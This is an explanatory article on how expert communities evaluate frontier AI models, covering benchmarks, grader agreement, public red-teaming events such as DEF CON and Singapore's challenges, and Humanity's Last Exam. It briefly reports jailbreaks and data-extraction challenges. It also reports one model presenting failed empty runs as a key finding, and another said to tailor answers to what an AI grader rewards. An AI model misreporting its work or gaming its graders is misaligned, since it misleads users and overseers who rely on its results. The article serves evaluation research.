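# Expert communities as independent evaluators of frontier AI models

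## What expert communities do when they test AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the term covers the newest models in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. Laboratories, the companies that develop these models, test them before release and publish many of the scores. Since 2023, a good deal of the testing has also depended on people with no part in building the models: mathematicians, physicians, journalists, translators, linguists, and volunteers who look for faults. An expert community is a group of people trained in the same field who share its standards, whether they organise as a learned society, a professional association or a handful of volunteers. Some communities design and run their own tests, while others supply the judgement that someone else's test depends on.

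Most tests take the form of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. When every task has one correct answer, specialists write an answer key, and a computer can mark the responses against it. Much professional work has no single correct answer. Two good doctors, for example, will word the same advice differently. For such tasks, specialists write a rubric, a list of criteria by which a judge scores an open-ended answer. A medical rubric might have one item for naming the right drug and another for warning the patient not to drink alcohol. The judge may be a person or another AI model. In blind grading, the judge does not know which system produced the answer, and so cannot favour a familiar name or mark an answer down because a machine wrote it.

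### Red-teaming, annotation and audits

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. Organisers crowdsource it by inviting many people to try at once, as they did at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. This testing can show that a model sometimes fails, for example by giving dangerous advice, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. A tester who succeeds on the fortieth attempt, having changed tactics after each refusal, has not measured a failure rate of one in forty, because ordinary users do not make those forty attempts.

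In expert annotation, specialists write test items, answer keys or rubrics, or they label what models produce. For example, academics wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, physicians wrote rubrics for OpenAI's HealthBench, and journalists checked AI assistants' news answers for a group of public broadcasters. Because the tasks stay fixed and every answer gets a mark, annotation produces a failure rate, such as 30 of 100 questions. This rate applies to daily use only as far as the questions resemble what people ask, and test authors often choose hard questions on purpose.

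An academic audit is a test that researchers outside the developer design, run and publish. Auditors also use methods from red-teaming and annotation, so an audit may establish a single failure, a rate or a ranking. Audits are especially well suited to comparing rival firms' products, since no firm is a neutral judge of its own. The yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation compares systems in this way, while First Proof tests whether models can solve problems from the contributing mathematicians' own research.

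Comparing models fairly is harder than scoring one model. The models have to do the same tasks under suitable conditions, judges have to grade them equally strictly, and there have to be enough tasks that luck is unlikely to explain the difference. On one leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, whose tasks come from professionals the company recruits, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5% (±4.7 points), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5% (±4.9). With margins this wide, the two-point gap is weak evidence about which model is better at the work.

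### Five links in a chain

Every project has to choose tasks, obtain access to the models, run them, judge the outputs and publish. A laboratory, a paid vendor, a learned society, a government or a group of volunteers may control any of these steps, and different parties may control different steps. A project can lose its independence at any one step, even if it is independent at the other four.

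The choice of tasks can determine how models rank. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the scores of two models that were two points apart on an overall index, GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed on software engineering, 164 to 167. Two honest test authors would have named different winners if one had favored mathematics tasks and the other software tasks.

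Commercial priorities also shape which domains evaluators test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialised data partners. They picked eleven domains where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. That choice is defensible for an investor, but a ministry that wants to know whether a model can handle benefit claims would learn little from the benchmark.

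The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises testers to define precisely what a test should measure before choosing the tasks. The guide, for outside evaluators from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, also warns that once testers have decided to grade by machine, they drift towards whatever a machine can score.

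Access is the part of an evaluation that developers control most firmly. Anyone may download an open-weight model and run it, but the strongest models sit on their developers' servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for deeper outside inspection, reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. A professional society that tests a public chatbot sees what its members' clients see, which is often the right thing to test, but it does not see the training process or the versions that the company uses internally. When a developer does give deeper access, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published. Even honest evaluators may therefore have examined only what the developer chose to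 show them.

How a model is run can change its score more than a new generation of model does. Testers often wrap a model in a harness, software that calls it many times, splits up the task and checks the steps. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Both figures are correct. The lower one is fairer for comparing models under equal conditions, while the higher one is closer to what a determined user could get out of this model. Volunteers who type questions into a free chat window will not get either result. A laboratory that runs the test or supplies the harness therefore has a large influence on the result, even when outsiders wrote every question.

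The pass mark alone can determine whether AI work is judged a success or a failure. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study that scored AI work from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the work was useful without edits, and by late 2025 models reached that mark on roughly 65% of tasks. When the researchers required a 9, meaning "superior" work, the chance of success never passed 50%, however much time the model had.

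The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses another standard. An AI's freelance project passes if human judges find it at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark came out. Some of that rise may come from the stronger harness the Center gave the newer models.

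Who grades the answers matters as much as the standard they use. The graders may be a vendor's contractors, a society's members or the laboratory's own employees, and increasingly they are AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives one reason for such a check in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one observer's impression and not a measurement, but the AI grader's own ratings could not reveal such a problem.

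Evaluators can still lose their independence at the publication stage, because a laboratory that commissioned the work may release only the flattering results and a government may release none. Even a willing publisher has to withhold some details. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises a Canadian government institute's case for being as open as possible about purpose and method, with exceptions for dangerous material such as data on biological weapons. Keeping test questions secret also protects the test, since a model that has trained on them may score well from memory, but it prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate published finding misleading within days or weeks.

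### When two judges disagree

Readers of a hand-graded test need to know whether a second judge would have given the same marks. The obvious measure of rater agreement is the share of answers on which two judges reach the same verdict. That share flatters judges who pass almost everything, because they will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

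kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two physicians each read the same 100 answers from a model. Each passes 90 of them, and they agree on 88. Their verdicts must then fall out like this:

| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge passes** | 84 | 6 |
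| **First judge fails** | 6 | 4 |

If the two had given their verdicts at random, each still passing 90% of answers, both would pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would therefore agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33.

The table shows why such a low kappa is justified. At least one physician failed 16 of the answers, but both failed only 4 of those. If the goal was to find unsafe advice, they mostly disagreed about which advice was unsafe. If each physician had passed half the answers and the two had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa a respectable 0.76.

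Because kappa depends on the pass rate, it tends to fall on the same benchmark as models improve and more answers pass, even if the judges work as carefully as before. Comparing kappas between projects can therefore mislead. Judges with a high kappa can also be wrong, since two specialists with the same training may make the same mistake, and blind grading will not prevent that. A low kappa shows that the score depends heavily on who did the marking. Organisers can respond by tightening the rubric or bringing in a third judge. In some fields they should probably report the disagreement instead, because competent practitioners differ.

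### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Human judges can find weaknesses that automatic scores miss, although they make more errors and automatic scores are cheap and perfectly consistent. Some of the best recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and staff graded the results by hand. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

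Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argued that ordinary benchmarks were all running into the same bottlenecks, and proposed subjective grading of tasks that people do regularly. A first full round followed in October 2026, with 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, then had one attempt at each task without human help.

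Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this figure is the share of rubric items the output met, and that a task scored at 65% still failed, since a manager would have sent every one of those pieces back. The index, which by then had GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, did not show how far either model fell short of acceptable work.

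These failures suggest that human graders can catch problems that automatic scoring misses. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and the report was complete could well have passed this work, but a researcher who has made the same mistake would notice it immediately. Despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's house style to follow, Claude Fable 5.1 drew a chart so crowded that it failed to communicate. Clutter of this kind is hard to define in an answer key.

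Epoch's verdicts still call for caution. The graders were Epoch staff applying their employer's standards, and another organisation might care less about clean charts and more about speed. The October round had only 11 tasks, so one or two could change a model's average a good deal. The graders also had a reason to be strict, since the software they were grading might replace them. However, Hong and colleagues report that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and that Epoch now partly automates the step. Graders trying to protect their jobs would be unlikely to do that, but dropping a task once a model can do it also lowers the average and makes it more likely that no model will meet the standard on the remaining tasks.

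## Public red-teaming events, from DEF CON to Singapore

Organisers of public red-teaming events get hundreds or thousands of testers, but give up control over the number of attempts, because testers decide for themselves what to try and when to stop. By contrast, when Epoch AI's staff graded models by hand, each model had one attempt at each task, so everyone knew how many attempts preceded a failure. Public events produce many failures, and organisers have redesigned the events several times since 2023, partly because those failures are so hard to interpret.

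### DEF CON 2023

The idea came from AI Village, a volunteer group that works on machine learning security and runs a programme at DEF CON in Las Vegas every year. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, written by one of the organisers, describes how the event almost didn't happen. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people posted its mistakes on social media, and the AI companies' lawyers and press officers assumed that the volunteers wanted to do the same. By the end of January 2023, the group had decided to cancel. Then Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, arranged a small trial with students in March. White House staff took an interest, and with their backing the companies agreed to take part. The negotiations added two conditions: participants would not know whose model they were testing, and the findings would not be disclosed for six months.

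That August, eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models for the event, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Mislove (2023) called the event the first public assessment of its kind in a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. Participants worked at laptops and had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. They chose tasks by subject and difficulty from a board like the one in the quiz show Jeopardy! Subjects ranged from faulty arithmetic to false statements about US law, and the organisers matched each task to a principle in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

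Players who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation to human judges. A rehearsal at Howard University in July had shown how much work judging would be, with about one judge for every five players. AI Village concluded that one person could sort the submissions but that final grades needed more than one person. The organiser had lacked the cultural background to grade several of the submissions.

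The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Players submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702. The slides give an acceptance rate (the share of reported failures that reviewers confirm) of 45.39%, but 2,702 is only 42.3% of 6,384. The higher figure would fit about 5,950 submissions. The organisers may have left out some 430 that nobody had graded, but the slides don't explain the difference. They also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, although the totals give 7.8. It is safer to use the totals, which put the acceptance rate at 42%.

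Those totals depend a good deal on which tasks players chose. Players had 2,350 conversations on a task about a hidden credit card number but 275 on one about false information on citizens' rights, which would presumably worry a government more.

The published data also do not show which developer's model was safest. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints parts of the organisers' final report, which explains that the data carried no developer labels and that the models were not equivalent. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, and others complete systems with extra layers of protection, so readers cannot tell which kind produced a given failure. People from Cohere and Google, two of the tested companies, helped write the report, and all the partners saw it before publication, although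 it describes its analysis as independent.

### One model and its published description

In conventional software, a single demonstration is usually enough to prove a security hole. But language models give varying answers to the same question and are known to fail sometimes. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, explain that one bad answer may fall within the failure rate the developer has already admitted, or may point to a deeper problem. They ran and judged the event's successor at DEF CON in August 2024 and designed it to tell these cases apart. Participants had to document a flaw, which the organisers defined as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits.

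Such a rule needs a published statement to measure against, so the organisers used a single model, OLMo from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, with a safety filter called WildGuard. They wrote a model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the event less flashy and more procedural than its predecessor, with a higher bar for proving failure.

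*How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (Shea-Blymyer, 2024) describes one claim on the card, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single answer to such a question doesn't disprove the claim, since the card allows for five in every hundred. But 15 answers out of 100 would be strong evidence against it. If the questions are independent, a model that really refused 95% would answer at least 15 in fewer than one in 7,000 such trials. The calculation also assumes that the tester hasn't left out any refusals, so the organisers logged every message and reply.

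Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. The judges came mainly from the Allen Institute and from the UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation. They played the part of a company deciding whether a report called for action, as AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* had announced. This was realistic, but it meant the developer helped judge complaints about its own product.

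McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed a single instance of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, the judges introduced a $50 award for good single cases alongside a $500 award for systematic flaws. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and by the end of the first day the judges had excluded these from the $50 award. While working through the reports, the judges also found that they had connected the safety filter in a more permissive way than they intended, so some of the problems participants found came from the event's own set-up.

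The event still led to a change in the model card. Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission by documenting that the model would give legal advice, some of it about laws that do not exist. The judges asked for 20 distinct examples before they would consider the larger award, and then amended the card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice. The warning informed people who read the card, but it did not stop the model from giving such advice.

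On the second day, the judges also stopped accepting reports in other languages because they had trouble grading those in Japanese and Korean. The rule made sense for a panel in Las Vegas, but it excluded most of the world's languages from the test.

### The American pilot and its missing report

A few weeks later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tried its own public event. NIST was piloting a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), and worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped to organise the 2023 event. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by people involved in the events, reports that any adult living in the United States could enrol online and that 457 did.

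Participants tested AI systems in three deliberately mild scenarios, including a meal planner that had to respect dietary restrictions and a television guide that had to avoid spoilers. The spoilers stood in for information that a system should protect, such as personal data. The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference, on 24–26 October 2024. The team tested office software that its owners had volunteered. It also assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide to such testing.

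The team wrote a report, but the government never published it. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a Decoder article based on a WIRED investigation, says that around 40 participants found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, and that political pressure reportedly kept the report from being published. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the report exists, mentions the date, January 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The US administration changed that month, which fits the political explanation but doesn't prove it. Kennedy and colleagues still refer to an "undisclosed" government partner and don't say how many vulnerabilities the team found. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how serious the 139 cases were or whether another team could reproduce them.

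The wider programme continued, and in November 2025 NIST published a report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), covering seven applications from five organisations. It deals with the pilot's three scenarios, so it does not replace the missing report on office software. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also partnered in a large public competition on the security of AI agents, which it describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

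The pilot report is useful here because NIST did not rely on red-teaming alone. It also put a fixed set of questions to each application and had people use the applications normally. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of them, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application | Fixed questions | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
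| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another. Within each row, though, red-teaming produced the worst score only for the travel planner, even though those testers were trying to cause trouble. Compared with red-teaming, the television guide did worse in ordinary use, and the meal planner did worse on the fixed questions. The scores are rough because they mix specialists' labels with testers' impressions, but they are a reason not to treat red-teaming results as an upper limit on everyday risk.

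### Singapore's list of biases

Singapore's event in late 2024 tested models in languages that the judges in Las Vegas could not handle. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the technology industry, organised the event with Humane Intelligence. The *Event Report* (2024) from the University of Tokyo, one of the partners, attributes the choice of languages to the mostly Western focus of earlier red-teaming. In November, 54 people from nine countries, including specialists in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, met in Singapore. In December, another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

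IMDA began by deciding which kinds of bias to look for, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). It held two online workshops, using the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering as a starting point. This widely used test of language models covers nine kinds of bias relevant to English speakers in the United States. Each expert brought at least ten examples of bias from their home country, in English and in a regional language, and the experts then voted on which categories mattered most in their countries.

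| Country | Partner institute | Regional language | Biases of most concern, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Mandarin | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Hindi | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional | Indonesian | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
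| Japan | University of Tokyo | Japanese | Gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Universiti Sains Malaysia | Malay | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | Malay | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | NAVER | Korean | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Thai | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
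| Vietnam | Hanoi University of Science and Technology | Vietnamese | Geography, gender, age |

An American test author would probably not have produced this list. The American benchmark has no category for caste. It has one for age, but the Vietnamese experts worried about prejudice against the young, in a society that defers to the old. For the event, the organisers merged the lists into four shared categories (gender; geography and national identity; race, religion and ethnicity; socio-economic status) and a fifth for country-specific concerns.

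The experts tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Aya and SEA-LION were small and not at the frontier even then. AI Singapore was also one of the nine partners, which gave it an interest in the outcome. The models had code names, and each country worked with three of the four.

IMDA wanted to study everyday use, so it told testers to behave like ordinary users, not hackers. It also wanted short examples that it could later turn into a benchmark, and it designed the scoring to encourage them. A case earned three points if the biased answer came after one message, two points after two messages, one point after three, and none after that. Teams received five extra points for covering at least four of the five categories, five for every five cases within one category, and ten for every ten unique cases.

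A team with ten unique one-message cases, two in each category, would score 30 + 5 + 10 = 45. If all ten cases came from one category, it would score 30 + 10 + 10 = 50. The scheme rewarded both breadth and depth, as IMDA intended, but with ten cases a team did slightly better by staying with a category that was going well. The scoring also affects one of the report's headline findings, that 86.1% of the accepted cases needed only a single message, because testers earned three times as many points for one-message cases as for three-message ones. IMDA may still be right to take the finding as a sign that bias is easy to bring out.

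Each country appointed an annotator fluent in its regional language to judge the flagged answers, and IMDA staff judged the English ones. All had a half-day of training, with a written guide and practice on borderline cases. They accepted the following numbers:

| | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
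| In person, total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |
| Online | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

IMDA calls annotation the hardest part of the project. The annotators ran short of time, and many disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" with no middle option. For example, a model that names the better paid of two professions may be repeating a prejudice or stating a fact. IMDA would have liked several annotators for the regional languages. Evaluators can't measure agreement between raters when only one person has judged an answer.

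The report acknowledges other limitations. Testers put different questions to different models, so the counts cannot be used to rank the models. Some questions forced the model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects that it may simply have picked the one mentioned first. A handful of experts also could not represent all of a country's languages and cultures.

### Why an acceptance rate is not a failure rate

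An acceptance rate is the share of submitted conversations that annotators confirm as failures, so it excludes conversations that testers didn't submit because the model behaved well. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations in each of two languages. In the first they submit 100 and the annotators accept 50, and in the second they submit 40 and the annotators accept 30. The acceptance rate is higher in the second language (75% against 50%), even though a smaller share of all its conversations contained a confirmed failure (3% against 5%). The acceptance rate also rises when testers submit only clear cases, even if the model hasn't changed.

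IMDA's own report wrongly states in one place that 55.6% of "all prompts" about race, religion and ethnicity led to a biased answer in English. Its table shows that this figure is 115 of the 207 answers that testers had flagged.

Counting every attempt helps only up to a point. At DEF CON in 2023, judges accepted a submission from 15.5% of conversations, but these averaged more than nine messages each and took place with unlabelled models of very different kinds. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming competitions, reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (about 3.4%) at an event with Britain's AI Security Institute. That rate applies to people who spent up to a month competing for $171,800 in prizes, and less skilled or less persistent testers would have had a different one. NIST used a questionnaire to ask red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked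 and how much effort it took. This at least records effort, though it relies on people's memories.

The best-known figure from Singapore is that 69.4% of the accepted in-person cases were in regional languages. IMDA reads it as a sign that safeguards may hold up less well outside English. However, most of the imbalance was already present in the submissions, 62.5% of which were in regional languages.

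Weaker safeguards could explain the gap between the two acceptance rates, 67.2% and 49.2%, but so could differences in how the two rounds worked. Different people judged the English and the regional answers. The testers did the English round first, so they had practice by the regional round and could reuse their questions. Many were also more comfortable in their own language, as IMDA acknowledges.

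The models' command of the languages also matters. According to IMDA, models did markedly worse in every regional language than in English, except for Mandarin and Hindi. In the testers' guide, these are also the only two regional languages that three of the four models officially supported. Two models supported each of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Vietnamese, and only one supported Malay. The guide's table does not include Indonesian. A model that half understands a question may give a biased answer because it is confused, not because a safeguard has failed. The person asking gets much the same result, but the developer would need to fix a different problem. The link between language support and performance is only suggestive, because IMDA checked language support for different versions of Llama and Aya than the ones people tested.

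It is still quite plausible that safeguards are weaker in Malay or Thai than in English. The Singapore figures are a good reason to test this properly, by asking each model the same translated questions the same number of times and having bilingual judges grade all the answers.

### The 2026 edition and the charge of theatre

IMDA changed the topic when the event returned in 2026. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, who tested whether applications built on AI models would leak confidential data. Each of the seven challenges hid a piece of information in a simulated application, and a participant succeeded by extracting it. This removed the trouble over borderline cases, since it was clear whether a participant had the hidden text. But the question was narrower and needed less of the cultural knowledge that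 had made the 2024 event distinctive.

Language still seemed to matter. One participant needed 1.09 hours to extract the data from an application in English but got it at once in Khmer. Comparing one person's results on the same application is fairer than comparing whole groups, but a single case could easily be a fluke, and the participant may have learned something from the first attempt. IMDA promised a full report later in 2026.

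Critics also raise a more basic question, whether such events make anyone safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six cases, including DEF CON 2023, and notes that a US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. It argues that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre, measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

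Kennedy and colleagues cite this criticism and agree that red-teaming is "not a silver bullet", but they argue that public events correct two faults of testing inside companies. The first is that in-house teams are often too alike and rely on the developer's idea of what counts as harm. The second is that general lists of harms are poorly suited to the places where people use the systems. In Singapore's workshops, experts named kinds of prejudice that an American benchmark had missed, which supports both points.

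Of these events, DEF CON 2024 has the best record of acting on findings, because the developer's staff attended and changed the model's documentation during the event. The American team's report, by contrast, was never made public. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, examines whose interests the practice protects. *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which funded the study, highlights the study's observations that red-teaming can do more good while a system is still in development than after it is finished, and that it can teach people where AI tools fail. An event can teach this even if its counts are useless for measurement. SeedAI made teaching a priority in 2023, when it flew in 220 students from 18 states.

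IMDA also plans to build benchmarks from the 2024 data, partly because human testing and annotation take a lot of labour. Unlike the event, those benchmarks could produce failure rates.

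## Humanity's Last Exam: a thousand academics write the questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of the kind that IMDA hopes to build from its event data. It has 2,500 published questions, on subjects from algebra to Biblical Hebrew, each with a short answer that a computer can mark. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, gathered the questions from academics in the autumn of 2024. They wanted a harder test because the best models were scoring above 90% on older ones, which made it hard to tell those models apart.

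### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, according to a paper that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors published in *Nature* in 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One contributor asked how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asked for a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. Each question had to have a single answer that specialists would accept and that a quick web search would not turn up. About a quarter of the published questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and 41% are on mathematics.

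Every question first had to pass a difficulty filter, which kept only questions that current models failed. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer each submitted question, and two more OpenAI models also tried those without images. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed. They logged more than 70,000 submissions, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Authors could change a question and resubmit it, so the number of different questions was probably well below 70,000.

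Reviewers with a graduate degree in the relevant field then read each question. In the first round, one to three of them suggested improvements to the author. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose the final set from about 6,000 candidates. According to Scale AI, the first public version, released in January 2025, had 3,000 questions. The organisers held some questions back to check later whether a model had memorised the published ones.

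Reviewers mainly checked that a question followed the guidelines, and they did not have to confirm that the answer was right. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' earlier account of the project, reviewers could skip checking an answer if it would take more than five minutes. Few questions that need graduate-level expertise can be checked that quickly. In practice, the correctness of an answer therefore depended mostly on the person who wrote it, although the organisers required a detailed solution and the author's name and institution.

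To catch remaining errors after publication, the organisers offered rewards until 21 March 2025 to anyone who reported a serious mistake in a question or answer. Reports had to go through a private form, and anyone who posted an error publicly lost the right to a reward. This rule kept answers off the internet, but it also discouraged people from discussing the errors openly. The organisers also looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those that were easy to find online. The final public version has 2,500 questions. Thousands of late submissions arrived after the release, and the organisers drew a second private set from them.

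### Prizes and authorship

The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a total of $500,000. At most 550 questions earned money, and they would make up only 22% of the published set even if all of them were in it. The organisers also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question, which was the only reward for questions that won no prize.

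Academics highly value co-authorship of a widely cited paper, and the offer of it helps explain how two organisations with half a million dollars could recruit so many specialists. But both co-authorship and prize money depended on writing a question that models failed and on satisfying reviewers who often did not check the answer. This could cause trouble even if nobody cheated, because an author who had made an honest mistake would see every model give a different answer and could easily take that as proof that the question was hard.

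### How a difficulty filter collects wrong answers

A difficulty filter cannot distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer key. If the key lists 12 and the correct answer is 14, a model that answers 14 is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose academics submit 1,000 questions and 5% have a wrong answer key. The models solve 80% of the questions with correct keys, and no model's answer matches a wrong key.

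| | Submitted | Removed because models match the key | Left after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 950 | 760 | 190 |
| Wrong key | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 760 | 240 |

Of the 240 questions left, 50 have a wrong answer key. That is 21%, about four times the rate among the submissions, because the filter removed most of the questions with correct keys and none of those with wrong ones.

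In general, if a share *e* of the submitted keys are wrong and the models solve a share *s* of the sound questions, then

share of wrong keys after the filter = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

Stronger models make the problem worse. With the same 5% of wrong answer keys, models that solved 90% of the sound questions would leave a set in which 34% of the keys were wrong. If they solved 95%, more than half would be wrong. Anyone who builds a test this way in late 2026 therefore has to check the keys much more carefully than the organisers had to in 2024. Reviewers can remove the errors, but only by working out the answers themselves, which is the slow part of the process.

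Wrong answer keys also limit how high a score can go. In the illustration, a perfect model would answer all 240 questions correctly but get credit for only 190, a score of 79%. To score higher, a model would have to reproduce some of the question writers' mistakes, most likely because it had seen the key.

The filter can also make models look more overconfident than they are. The organisers asked each model to state its confidence in every answer and calculated a calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that states 80% confidence in its answers to a group of questions and gets 80% of them right is well calibrated on that group. If the same model serves as the filter, only the 20% of questions it got wrong remain, and on those its stated confidence is 80% but its accuracy is zero.

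GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 were all used to filter the questions, and they had calibration errors of 83% to 89% on the ones that remained. Four models that were not used in the filtering, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, had errors of 50% to 75%. These are still high, so some of the overconfidence was probably real, but errors in the answer key would also make a model look overconfident when it was confident and correct.

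### What the audits found

Before the release, the organisers had students from leading American universities work through a sample of questions in full. When a student disagreed with the answer key, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed the question until they reached a consensus. The organisers used the first audit to find common faults, such as open-ended wording, and corrected or removed similar questions across the set. They then audited a fresh sample and found an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set. Each sample had 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, but 300 according to Phan and colleagues. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus five percentage points.

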